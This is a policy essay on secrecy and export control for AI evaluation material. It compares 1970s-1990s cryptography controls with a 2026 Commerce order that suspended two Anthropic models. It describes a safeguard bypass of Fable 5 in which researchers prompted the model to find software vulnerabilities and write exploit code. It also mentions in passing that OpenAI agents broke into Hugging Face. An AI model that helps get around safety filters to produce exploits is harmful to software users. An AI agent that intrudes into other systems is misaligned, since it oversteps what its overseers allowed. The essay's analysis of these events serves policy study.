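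Outside appeal often succeeds, as the panel's figures show, but it is slow. In Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026), a researcher describes requesting a legal analysis of a proposed digital currency in November 2022. The Justice Department found the documents in 2024 and refused to release them in 2025, and the researcher's lawsuit was dismissed in 2026. This is one requester's account of a single case unrelated to AI. Protect Democracy got its refusal in 12 weeks, but only by suing. By then, OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, according to its chief executive in CBS News' report, and had begun releasing it.

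Of these remedies, only sample audits can find mistakes nobody suspected and measure how common they are. The 2006 audit did both, and agencies then accepted tighter rules for withdrawing records. A 2010 law required inspectors general to evaluate their departments' classification in two rounds, the second due by 2016. Congress should have made the duty permanent, since a one-off audit cannot show whether classification is improving.

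### An audit of the example suite

Suppose an agency commissioned the 100 biological questions and the guide took effect on 1 January 2027. The model answered each question ten times, producing 1,000 transcripts. Staff stored them all as Secret until someone could check their contents, as the guide's users were advised to do. A year later, evaluators have graded the answers, but nobody has reviewed the markings.

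An auditor checks a sample of the 1,000 transcripts, because reading them all at half an hour each would take one reader 500 hours. The auditor draws 50 at random from the 250 on the five critical steps and 50 from the other 750. Two cleared biologists who did not set the original levels read all 100 separately, which takes 100 hours in total. They then settle their disagreements and record the level the guide requires for each transcript.

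Suppose they find that five of the 50 sampled critical transcripts are marked too high, and 30 of the other 50. Applying those rates, 10% and 60%, to the full groups gives an estimate of 25 and 450 transcripts, or 475 of the 1,000, with a margin of error of about 100 either way. Dividing the 35 mistakes by the 100 sampled transcripts would give 35%, which is too low because the auditor deliberately sampled a larger share of the critical ones.

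The auditor should also check for secrets that staff wrongly marked unclassified, because an audit that looks only for needless secrecy would push staff to release too much. Suppose the biologists also read 60 random passages that staff marked unclassified and find no secrets. If 5% of all such passages contained a secret, a sample of 60 would still contain none about one time in 20. The biologists should therefore read every unclassified passage about a critical step.

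The auditor should also check the guide, since staff can correctly follow a bad rule. Eight of its ten entries had review dates in April or July 2027. They should ask whether those reviews happened, who carried them out and whether the stated harm is still realistic. If journals have since published what a transcript says about a critical step, the transcript may be needlessly secret even if staff marked it correctly under the guide.

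The agency should then fix the cause of the mistakes, a temporary marking without a deadline, before it relabels individual files. From now on, someone should review each transcript within 30 days, starting with the non-critical steps, where most of the needless secrecy is. If a review misses the deadline, the file should go to a named official, who must review it or explain the delay in writing. It should not be released automatically, because 225 of the 250 critical transcripts probably do need to stay Secret. The agency can publish the error rates every year without revealing any questions, so outsiders can see whether the rates fall.

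## Two attempts to control privately developed technology

An agency that pays for a test can classify it and later audit what it classified. It has much less power over technology that private people develop with their own money. The American government has tried to control such technology through export law instead, against cryptographers starting in the 1970s and against Anthropic in June 2026.

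### A warning to cryptographers

For decades the NSA did most of the advanced American work on cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret. In the mid-1970s researchers at Stanford and MIT invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, and planned to publish their work.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this research. He warned that encryption was on the US Munitions List, so authors who presented technical data about it at international conferences might be exporting arms without a licence. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and the Senate's intelligence committee later accepted that.

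Stanford's lawyers thought publication was legal, but could not promise to defend the students of Martin Hellman, one of the inventors, if the government prosecuted them. Hellman presented their work for them at a conference that October. MIT held back copies of its paper on the RSA cipher for months, although readers all over the world had requested them. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private researchers from disclosing their own ideas, but the rules stayed in place.

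### How the NSA reviewed papers

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, still wanted to see papers before publication. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended a voluntary scheme. An author could send a manuscript to the NSA while a journal was considering it. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, and could publish even if the committee sided with the NSA.

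One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device, and had withdrawn it only after protests.

Little is known about the results. The NSA said it objected to only a small share of the papers it saw, but that count excludes papers that authors never sent or never wrote. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the changes protected anything.

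A 1989 case shows how easily the scheme could fail. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, who had designed fast encryption methods for ordinary computers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. But Merkle had already sent a copy to a reviewer, who passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Voluntary review could keep a paper secret only if everyone with a copy cooperated, including people who had never agreed to the review.

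### Zimmermann and Bernstein

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. Officials did not treat printed books as munitions, so a foreign buyer could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

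Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. In 1992 the department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). President Clinton then moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and Patel ruled against those rules too.

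In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly to the licensing procedure, because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, faced no firm deadline for a final decision, and could not be challenged in court over a refusal. The court withdrew this opinion in September so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they could. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeal ruling, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

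### Why the controls gave way

The controls were tolerable while encryption was specialist equipment for governments and banks. By the mid-1990s, anyone who shopped online needed it. Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker version with 40-bit keys for export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

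Foreign companies sold the strong encryption products that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. By then, the controls were costing American firms sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to get it. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export most encryption products after a technical review, and let people post source code online if they told the department where it was.

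Outsiders cannot measure how much intelligence the controls preserved. In 1996, a National Research Council committee accepted that the controls had helped intelligence gathering by slowing the spread of strong encryption, but recommended relaxing them gradually. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearances and heard secret evidence, and those thirteen concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without it.

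The weak export products also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on weak keys designed to satisfy the old export rules.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

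Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes a copy seen by Bloomberg, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

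The document was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

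Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power under the 2018 act before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

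The military-intelligence ground fits the order badly. It concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Germans too.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

A deemed export requires a release of controlled technology. Fable 5 users send prompts and receive text, while the model's weights stay on a server, and it is unclear whether this releases any controlled technology.

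Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also let a company give a foreign person in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, without it counting as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

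Past practice also favours Anthropic. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

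The government could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The government could also say that an individual answer can be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this second reply arguable.

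The second reply is better, because the user does receive the answer. But it justifies controlling only dangerous answers, and the order covered every use of the models, including help with a cover letter. A ban that wide makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

No court decided the issue. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped its case after access returned.

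In November the bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It restricts chip exports to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Security Act has still not become law, so the bureau's authority for parts of the rule is unclear. The rule does not settle whether answering a prompt is an export. It also formally removes an earlier, unenforced control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

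### The government's security concern

Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also says no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. An official who heard that somebody had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards three days after its release had good reason to worry.

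The report came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

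### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It added that the American government, the British institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to withdraw a model, nobody could release a new one.

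Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

This comparison is the best public evidence about the bypass, because another laboratory with Amazon's report could repeat it. It is strong evidence against the claim that the report revealed a new weapon. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the company's first statement mentioned the discovery of minor flaws but not the exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June. The comparison also cannot show that the bypass would have failed on harder targets, where Fable 5 might have done better than its competitors.

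### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly blocks more harmless coding requests. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious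 activity. The department can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises. The law firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the outcome is partisan, but it is right that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides no appeal.

### What remains unexplained

Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Among other things, they asked which technical tests supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

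These questions still have no full answer in the public record. Kessler did not tell the House committee what the government's evaluation had found. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide ban.

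It is also unclear why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had given that model fewer safeguards and restricted it to selected partners, so officials learned little new about Mythos 5 from a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They may have been worried about foreign partners or staff, but they have not said so.

Politics may have influenced the June order. The administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the government also negotiated quickly and lifted the controls within three weeks, so these facts do not prove that the security concern was a pretext. Without the underlying evaluation, outsiders cannot reliably tell how much each motive mattered.

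### Comparing the two cases

| | Cryptography, 1977–2000 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the technology | Researchers and companies at first, then anyone with a copy | Anthropic, which could switch off access |
| What the government controlled | Exports of encryption products, source code and technical data | Foreign persons' access to two models |
| Who bore the cost | Researchers, American software companies and users with weak encryption | Anthropic, its customers worldwide and its foreign staff |
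| What security it gained | A slower spread of strong encryption; the intelligence value is secret | A block on one narrow bypass and promises of closer cooperation |

No one could recall PGP once strangers had copied it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because customers had never held a copy, which made the 2026 order far easier to enforce. The order was also far less targeted. Export controls in the 1990s let Americans use strong encryption within the United States, but the order took both models away from Americans as well. The think tank CEPA points out that people using the models to find and fix security flaws were among those who lost access.

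If Anthropic's comparison is right, the security gain in 2026 was probably small, because an attacker could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7, much as foreign buyers in the 1990s could get strong encryption from non-American companies. The promises of cooperation may matter more than the new classifier, but Anthropic was already giving the government early access to its models.

### What this means for evaluation material

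The June order controlled access to models. It did not restrict Amazon's report, the prompts in it or Anthropic's test results, and Anthropic described the technique publicly that evening.

Commerce could use the same kind of letter on evaluation documents. Its legal position would be stronger because anyone who opens an answer key reads the information itself, which is plainly a release, whereas prompting Fable 5 does not reveal the weights. In the example suite, an "is informed" letter could end the British, German and Canadian evaluators' licence-free access to answers on most listed pathogens in a single evening. The department would need a ground such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which it applied in June to every foreign person in the world.

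Controlling a model also interrupts its testing. From 12 to 26 June, Anthropic could not give its foreign employees access to either model without a licence, while it needed people to study the bypass and check a repair. A similar order on the example developer's model would remove four of its 12 evaluators and stop the British institute from repeating the test. The developer should therefore have American substitutes ready for the specialists it would lose.

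The dispute was about an evaluation result that few people had seen. Anthropic, Amazon and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique extends what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would rate the June bypass as minor. Still, agreed criteria and a confidential file containing the prompts, the outputs and the results from weaker models would have given both sides something to check before anyone switched off a model.

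Voluntary review of the kind the NSA tried might work better for evaluation material than it did for cryptography. Encryption is useful only if many people have it, and cryptographers trust a cipher only after outsiders have tried to break it, but an answer key can be useful with only a dozen readers. The developer could also ask an agency to review the key before sharing it, when there are few copies to track. But the developer would have to record every reader, because the NSA persuaded Xerox to withhold Merkle's paper and still lost control of it through a single copy.

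## Why rules built for state secrets fit AI models poorly

Secrecy suited nuclear weapons unusually well. In the early years, the government and its contractors held most of the knowledge of how to build a bomb. A design was useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which only very large plants could make. Few countries were trying to work out the same facts, and the weapons laboratories had enough cleared scientists to check each other's work. Nobody could take back a secret once it was out, as the *Progressive* case showed, but the shortage of fissile material limited what a reader could do with it.

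Under these conditions, withholding a single number could matter a great deal. Mark and Scher quote Quist's account of how physicists began holding back papers in 1940, two years before Groves took over the bomb project. The most important was probably a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American result might have corrected their mistake.

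AI models and the material used to test them meet some of these conditions and fail others:

| | Nuclear weapon design | Expert answer key | Elicitation method | Score for each step | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Mostly the government and its contractors | A private developer and a few evaluators | Developers, academics and ordinary users | The developer, and anyone who runs a similar test | The developer, or everyone if it publishes them |
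| What limits its use | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Laboratory skill and equipment | Access to the model | Access to the model | Specialised chips |
| How soon others find it | Years | Perhaps years, or sooner if a public model can work it out | Sometimes within days | As soon as they test the model | Months, for a model of similar ability |
| Whether the holder can recall it | No | Perhaps, while a dozen known people have it | No | No, but it goes out of date | No, once someone has a copy |
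| Who must see it to check it | Cleared weapons scientists | A few specialists | Everyone who builds safeguards against it | Regulators, customers and outside researchers | Very few people, since most testers only need to use the model |

### Which items resemble a nuclear secret

The answer key is the evaluation material most like a state secret. Very few people may know an expert's unpublished solution to a critical step, and a small panel can check it. The main difference from a nuclear bomb design is that a biological weapon needs nothing as scarce as plutonium. Fewer obstacles therefore remain after a leak, which makes secrecy more important for the answer key.

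An elicitation method is a poor candidate for long-term secrecy, because many people look for ways around a model's safeguards and the engineers who have to block the method need its details. Keeping it secret for a few weeks while they block it is sensible, but a ten-year classification would mostly keep it from the people trying to fix the problem. Methods that took a specialist team months to develop deserve longer protection, since fewer outsiders are likely to find them.

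Evaluation scores fit the pattern of nuclear secrecy worst. Anyone with access to the model and a decent set of questions can produce similar scores, and a score has little value to the public if nobody outside the company can see it. Step scores are worth withholding only while the model is in use.

A model's weights are more like a weapon than like secret information about one. A thief can run them without understanding them, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Computer security therefore matters more than rules about who may know what. A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can switch off weights that strangers have downloaded.

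### How long secrecy lasts

A simple model shows why the number of rivals matters so much. Suppose *k* groups are independently looking for the same finding, and each has a constant rate *r* of discovering it per year. The average time until one of them succeeds is

*T* = 1 / (*kr*).

The chance that none has succeeded after *t* years is e^(−*krt*). With *r* = 0.2, the results are:

| Groups looking | Average time until rediscovery | Chance that nobody has found it after a year |
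|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 82% |
| 5 | 1 year | 37% |
| 20 | 3 months | 2% |

The German reactor programme was close to the top row, whereas a trick for getting past a popular chatbot's safeguards is probably below the bottom row.

Secrets in AI last less time than the model predicts, because it assumes that the groups do not learn from each other and that *r* stays constant. AI researchers do learn from each other when they change jobs, read the same papers and train models on competitors' outputs. Better tools also make most discoveries easier over time, and rivals who hear that something is possible know where to look.

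The formula also assumes that any rediscovery ends the secret. This understates how useful secrecy is, because a university group that finds a dangerous answer may keep quiet too. If the aim is to estimate how long a weapon-maker will go without the answer, *k* should include only weapon-makers and people likely to publish. If two such groups are stuck on a biological step and each has a rediscovery rate of 0.05 a year, secrecy keeps the answer from weapon-makers for ten years on average. That is a strong reason to protect the answers on critical steps, even if most other evaluation material will not stay secret for long.

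Adding leaks to the model as a further rate, *q*, gives *T* = 1 / (*kr* + *q*). The Defense Department's 1970 task force expected a secret to last one year, which corresponds roughly to *q* = 1. Leaks at that rate cut the average from five years to ten months with one rival, but only from 3 months to 2.4 with 20 rivals. Tight security is therefore most worthwhile for secrets that few others are likely to discover.

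Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the frontier. The formula gives the same lag for 15 groups with a rate of 0.2 each. The comparison is rough because Epoch's figure describes the lag in general ability, not the time to rediscover one finding, and because open-weight developers learn some things from published work rather than rediscovering them independently.

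Even so, four months is short compared with the time state secrecy procedures take. A contractor's employee who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would typically wait eight months. If the lag held, people could have been downloading a model of similar ability for the last four of those months.

### A model produces new information on demand

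As Just Security explains, export control has a different problem because its rules assume that someone sends identifiable information to a known recipient. An engineer who emails a drawing abroad can check what it contains and who will receive it. A public chatbot writes a new answer for each user only after the user asks, often without reliable information about who or where that user is.

It is not obvious who the exporter is when an AI model reveals controlled information. The user receives the information and so cannot be exporting it. Just Security concludes that the exporter is probably the company that built the model and gave the user access. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so the company would not automatically escape liability by showing that the user had tricked the model.

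The Law Reform Institute, whose work the article draws on, tested whether AI models could already produce export-controlled technical data. Working with a former State Department export specialist, it asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced likely ITAR technical data in at least one category in response to plain questions, without jailbreaks. But nobody built the equipment to check whether the answers were correct. The institute also withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, a weakness it shares with other secret evaluations.

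A company in this position has three bad options. It can try to review every answer before sending it, but that requires experts and reliable knowledge of each user's nationality. If people ask a million questions a day and each answer takes half an hour to check, the company would need 62,500 full-time reviewers. It can block whole technical subjects, which would make the model much less useful to engineers and students. Or it can release the model without either safeguard and risk breaking the law.

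The article slightly overstates how new the problem is. Export rules already cover conversation, and an engineer on the telephone also produces information on demand. But the engineer usually knows who is calling, can hear where the questions are leading, and can hang up. A company cannot supervise millions of conversations this way, and its pre-release tests can only sample the answers users might later get.

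Export law also lets the Commerce Department relax a control when a comparable item is available abroad. Officials make that judgement item by item, which works poorly for a foreign model that can produce information in dozens of controlled categories. Just Security recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest. That seems right, because no filter will catch everything.

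This objection applies much less to evaluation material, so the old rules can work tolerably well for a test even if they work badly for the model being tested. An answer key is a fixed document with a short list of readers, which is the kind of thing export law was written for. Transcripts are also fixed once the test ends.

### The case for classifying AI research

The best argument for extending state secrecy starts from the fact that the government cannot classify a private company's training methods or biological answers, because it does not own them. Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for a law letting agencies classify sensitive AI research done outside government. They think Congress would have to pass a new statute, because existing powers do not cover such research.

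AI chips have been compared to fissile material, and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. If a published method let people train a dangerous model cheaply, nobody could withdraw the method afterwards. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else having one.

The fact that no private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon is weak evidence that secrecy works. Spies and journalists have exposed a good deal of nuclear information since 1945, including the ideas behind the hydrogen bomb. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get, and that has probably stopped private groups more than a lack of information has. So classifying AI research would help much more if chips were as scarce and as easy to track as those materials.

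Early AI research, at least, does not require conspicuous facilities. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had been developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements help much more at large scale, so a rogue group might discover a method in an office and still need a conspicuous data centre to make full use of it.

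A more drastic proposal would stop the research instead of hiding it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that brings superintelligent AI closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. On the figures above, roughly half of the innovations studied needed less hardware than this limit.

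The paper acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. It also estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American classification law would face the same difficulty, because it could silence American researchers but would leave foreign laboratories free to find and publish the same things.

An international ban has an advantage over classification because it reduces the number of people searching. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose 20 groups are searching for a method, each with a discovery rate of 0.2 per year, and the rate falls in proportion to effort. The average wait would rise from three months to 2.5 years with a cut to 10%, and to 25 years with a cut to 1%. Scher calls his estimate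 speculative, and the wait varies tenfold across its range. AI systems that can do research would also undermine the calculation, since they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human scientists.

A ban would do far more harm than classification, because it would stop useful work along with dangerous work. But secrecy in one country achieves very little when many laboratories are about to discover the same method. Supporters of secrecy need to explain why a delay of a few months would justify a new system of criminal law.

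### Prior restraint and the replies to it

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle in the United States. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Under a test from the Pentagon Papers case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

Mark and Scher expect a scheme for classifying private AI research to face this test whenever the government enforces it. The Pentagon Papers case showed that classifying a document is not enough to meet the test. In 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated that AI could cause destruction comparable to a nuclear bomb's. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face and done real harm, but a court would struggle to call that irreparable damage to the nation.

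A government can punish publication afterwards instead of preventing it. This avoids the strictest legal test, but by then the secret is out. Prosecutors are reluctant to bring such cases because a trial can reveal more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline.

Another argument is that much of AI is not speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably not protect model weights as speech, because weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn an idea. Courts have often allowed restrictions on software because of what it does. In 2008, for example, a federal court upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software. But the same reasoning suggests that training algorithms are protected, because people write them, discuss them and teach them to students. The argument is therefore much more useful for controlling weights than for classifying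 research papers.

Supporters of control can also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 Supreme Court case. A charity wanted to teach two groups that the government had designated as terrorist how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Court let the government forbid this without proving that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the case would help defend a licensing system for models, especially if the feared harm was help with biological weapons rather than the more abstract risk of losing control of an AI.

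*Holder* offers less support for classifying research. The law in that case covered help given to named groups or coordinated with them, and the Court stressed that the law did not restrict independent advocacy. Someone who posts a paper on training methods is addressing the public rather than helping a particular group.

Courts may be more likely to uphold licensing if the procedure is fair. They look for clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. The encryption controls of the 1990s lacked several of these safeguards, as would any system that let officials withhold permission indefinitely for secret reasons.

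Suppressing an answer key would be easier for the government to defend in court than banning a field of research. The government could identify the critical step, explain what the answer would let someone do, and ask to suppress only a few pages. It will rarely need to go to court, though, because most developers want to keep their answer keys secret. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a confidentiality agreement between a developer and its evaluators is not a prior restraint. For this material, voluntary secrecy is legally simpler than a new classification law, provided the developer is competent and honest.

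### Representative Maloy's bill

A narrower bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct the NNSA to set up a programme to evaluate the nuclear risks of advanced AI. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9965 on 27 July 2026, with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as co-sponsor.

The ATOMIC Act defines advanced AI as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Deseret News, 2026), a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. National laboratories would test such models for dangerous abilities and for ways around their safeguards. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) says the bill would cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, but Deseret News reports that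 heavy use of computing power could also bring a developer within its scope. Covered developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets.

Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the bill was about finding out what models can do and was "not putting guardrails on" them. It would not classify AI research, which makes it easier to defend than a general secrecy law. The old rules fit nuclear information best, and the laboratories already have people who can tell whether an answer is correct without spreading a secret any further.

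The bill's definition of "AI nuclear incidents" could cause trouble because it includes generating Restricted Data, alongside losing control of a nuclear weapon. Restricted Data ranges widely in importance, so a model that repeated a minor secret from an old library book could cause an AI nuclear incident. Recording the incident would also confirm that the model's answer was secret, which Energy Department staff are supposed to avoid. The detailed list of incidents would therefore have to stay classified, though the department could publish the total and say how many were serious.

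Caprio also argued that testing the largest developers would in effect test smaller ones, because many smaller models are trained on larger models' answers. This is only partly convincing, because a model trained this way may pick up the larger model's knowledge without its safeguards. Reassuring test results for the larger model would then be little evidence that the smaller one is safe. The $2 billion threshold could leave out the developers with the least help in deciding whether their nuclear questions are secret.

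Under the bill, the department would report to Congress within a year on the capabilities and risks it had found and on whether further legislation was needed. It would then send annual updates for the rest of the programme's seven years. At the pace Epoch estimates for open-weight models, a finding made just after one report could be out of date well before the next, so the laboratories would also need a way to warn developers urgently.
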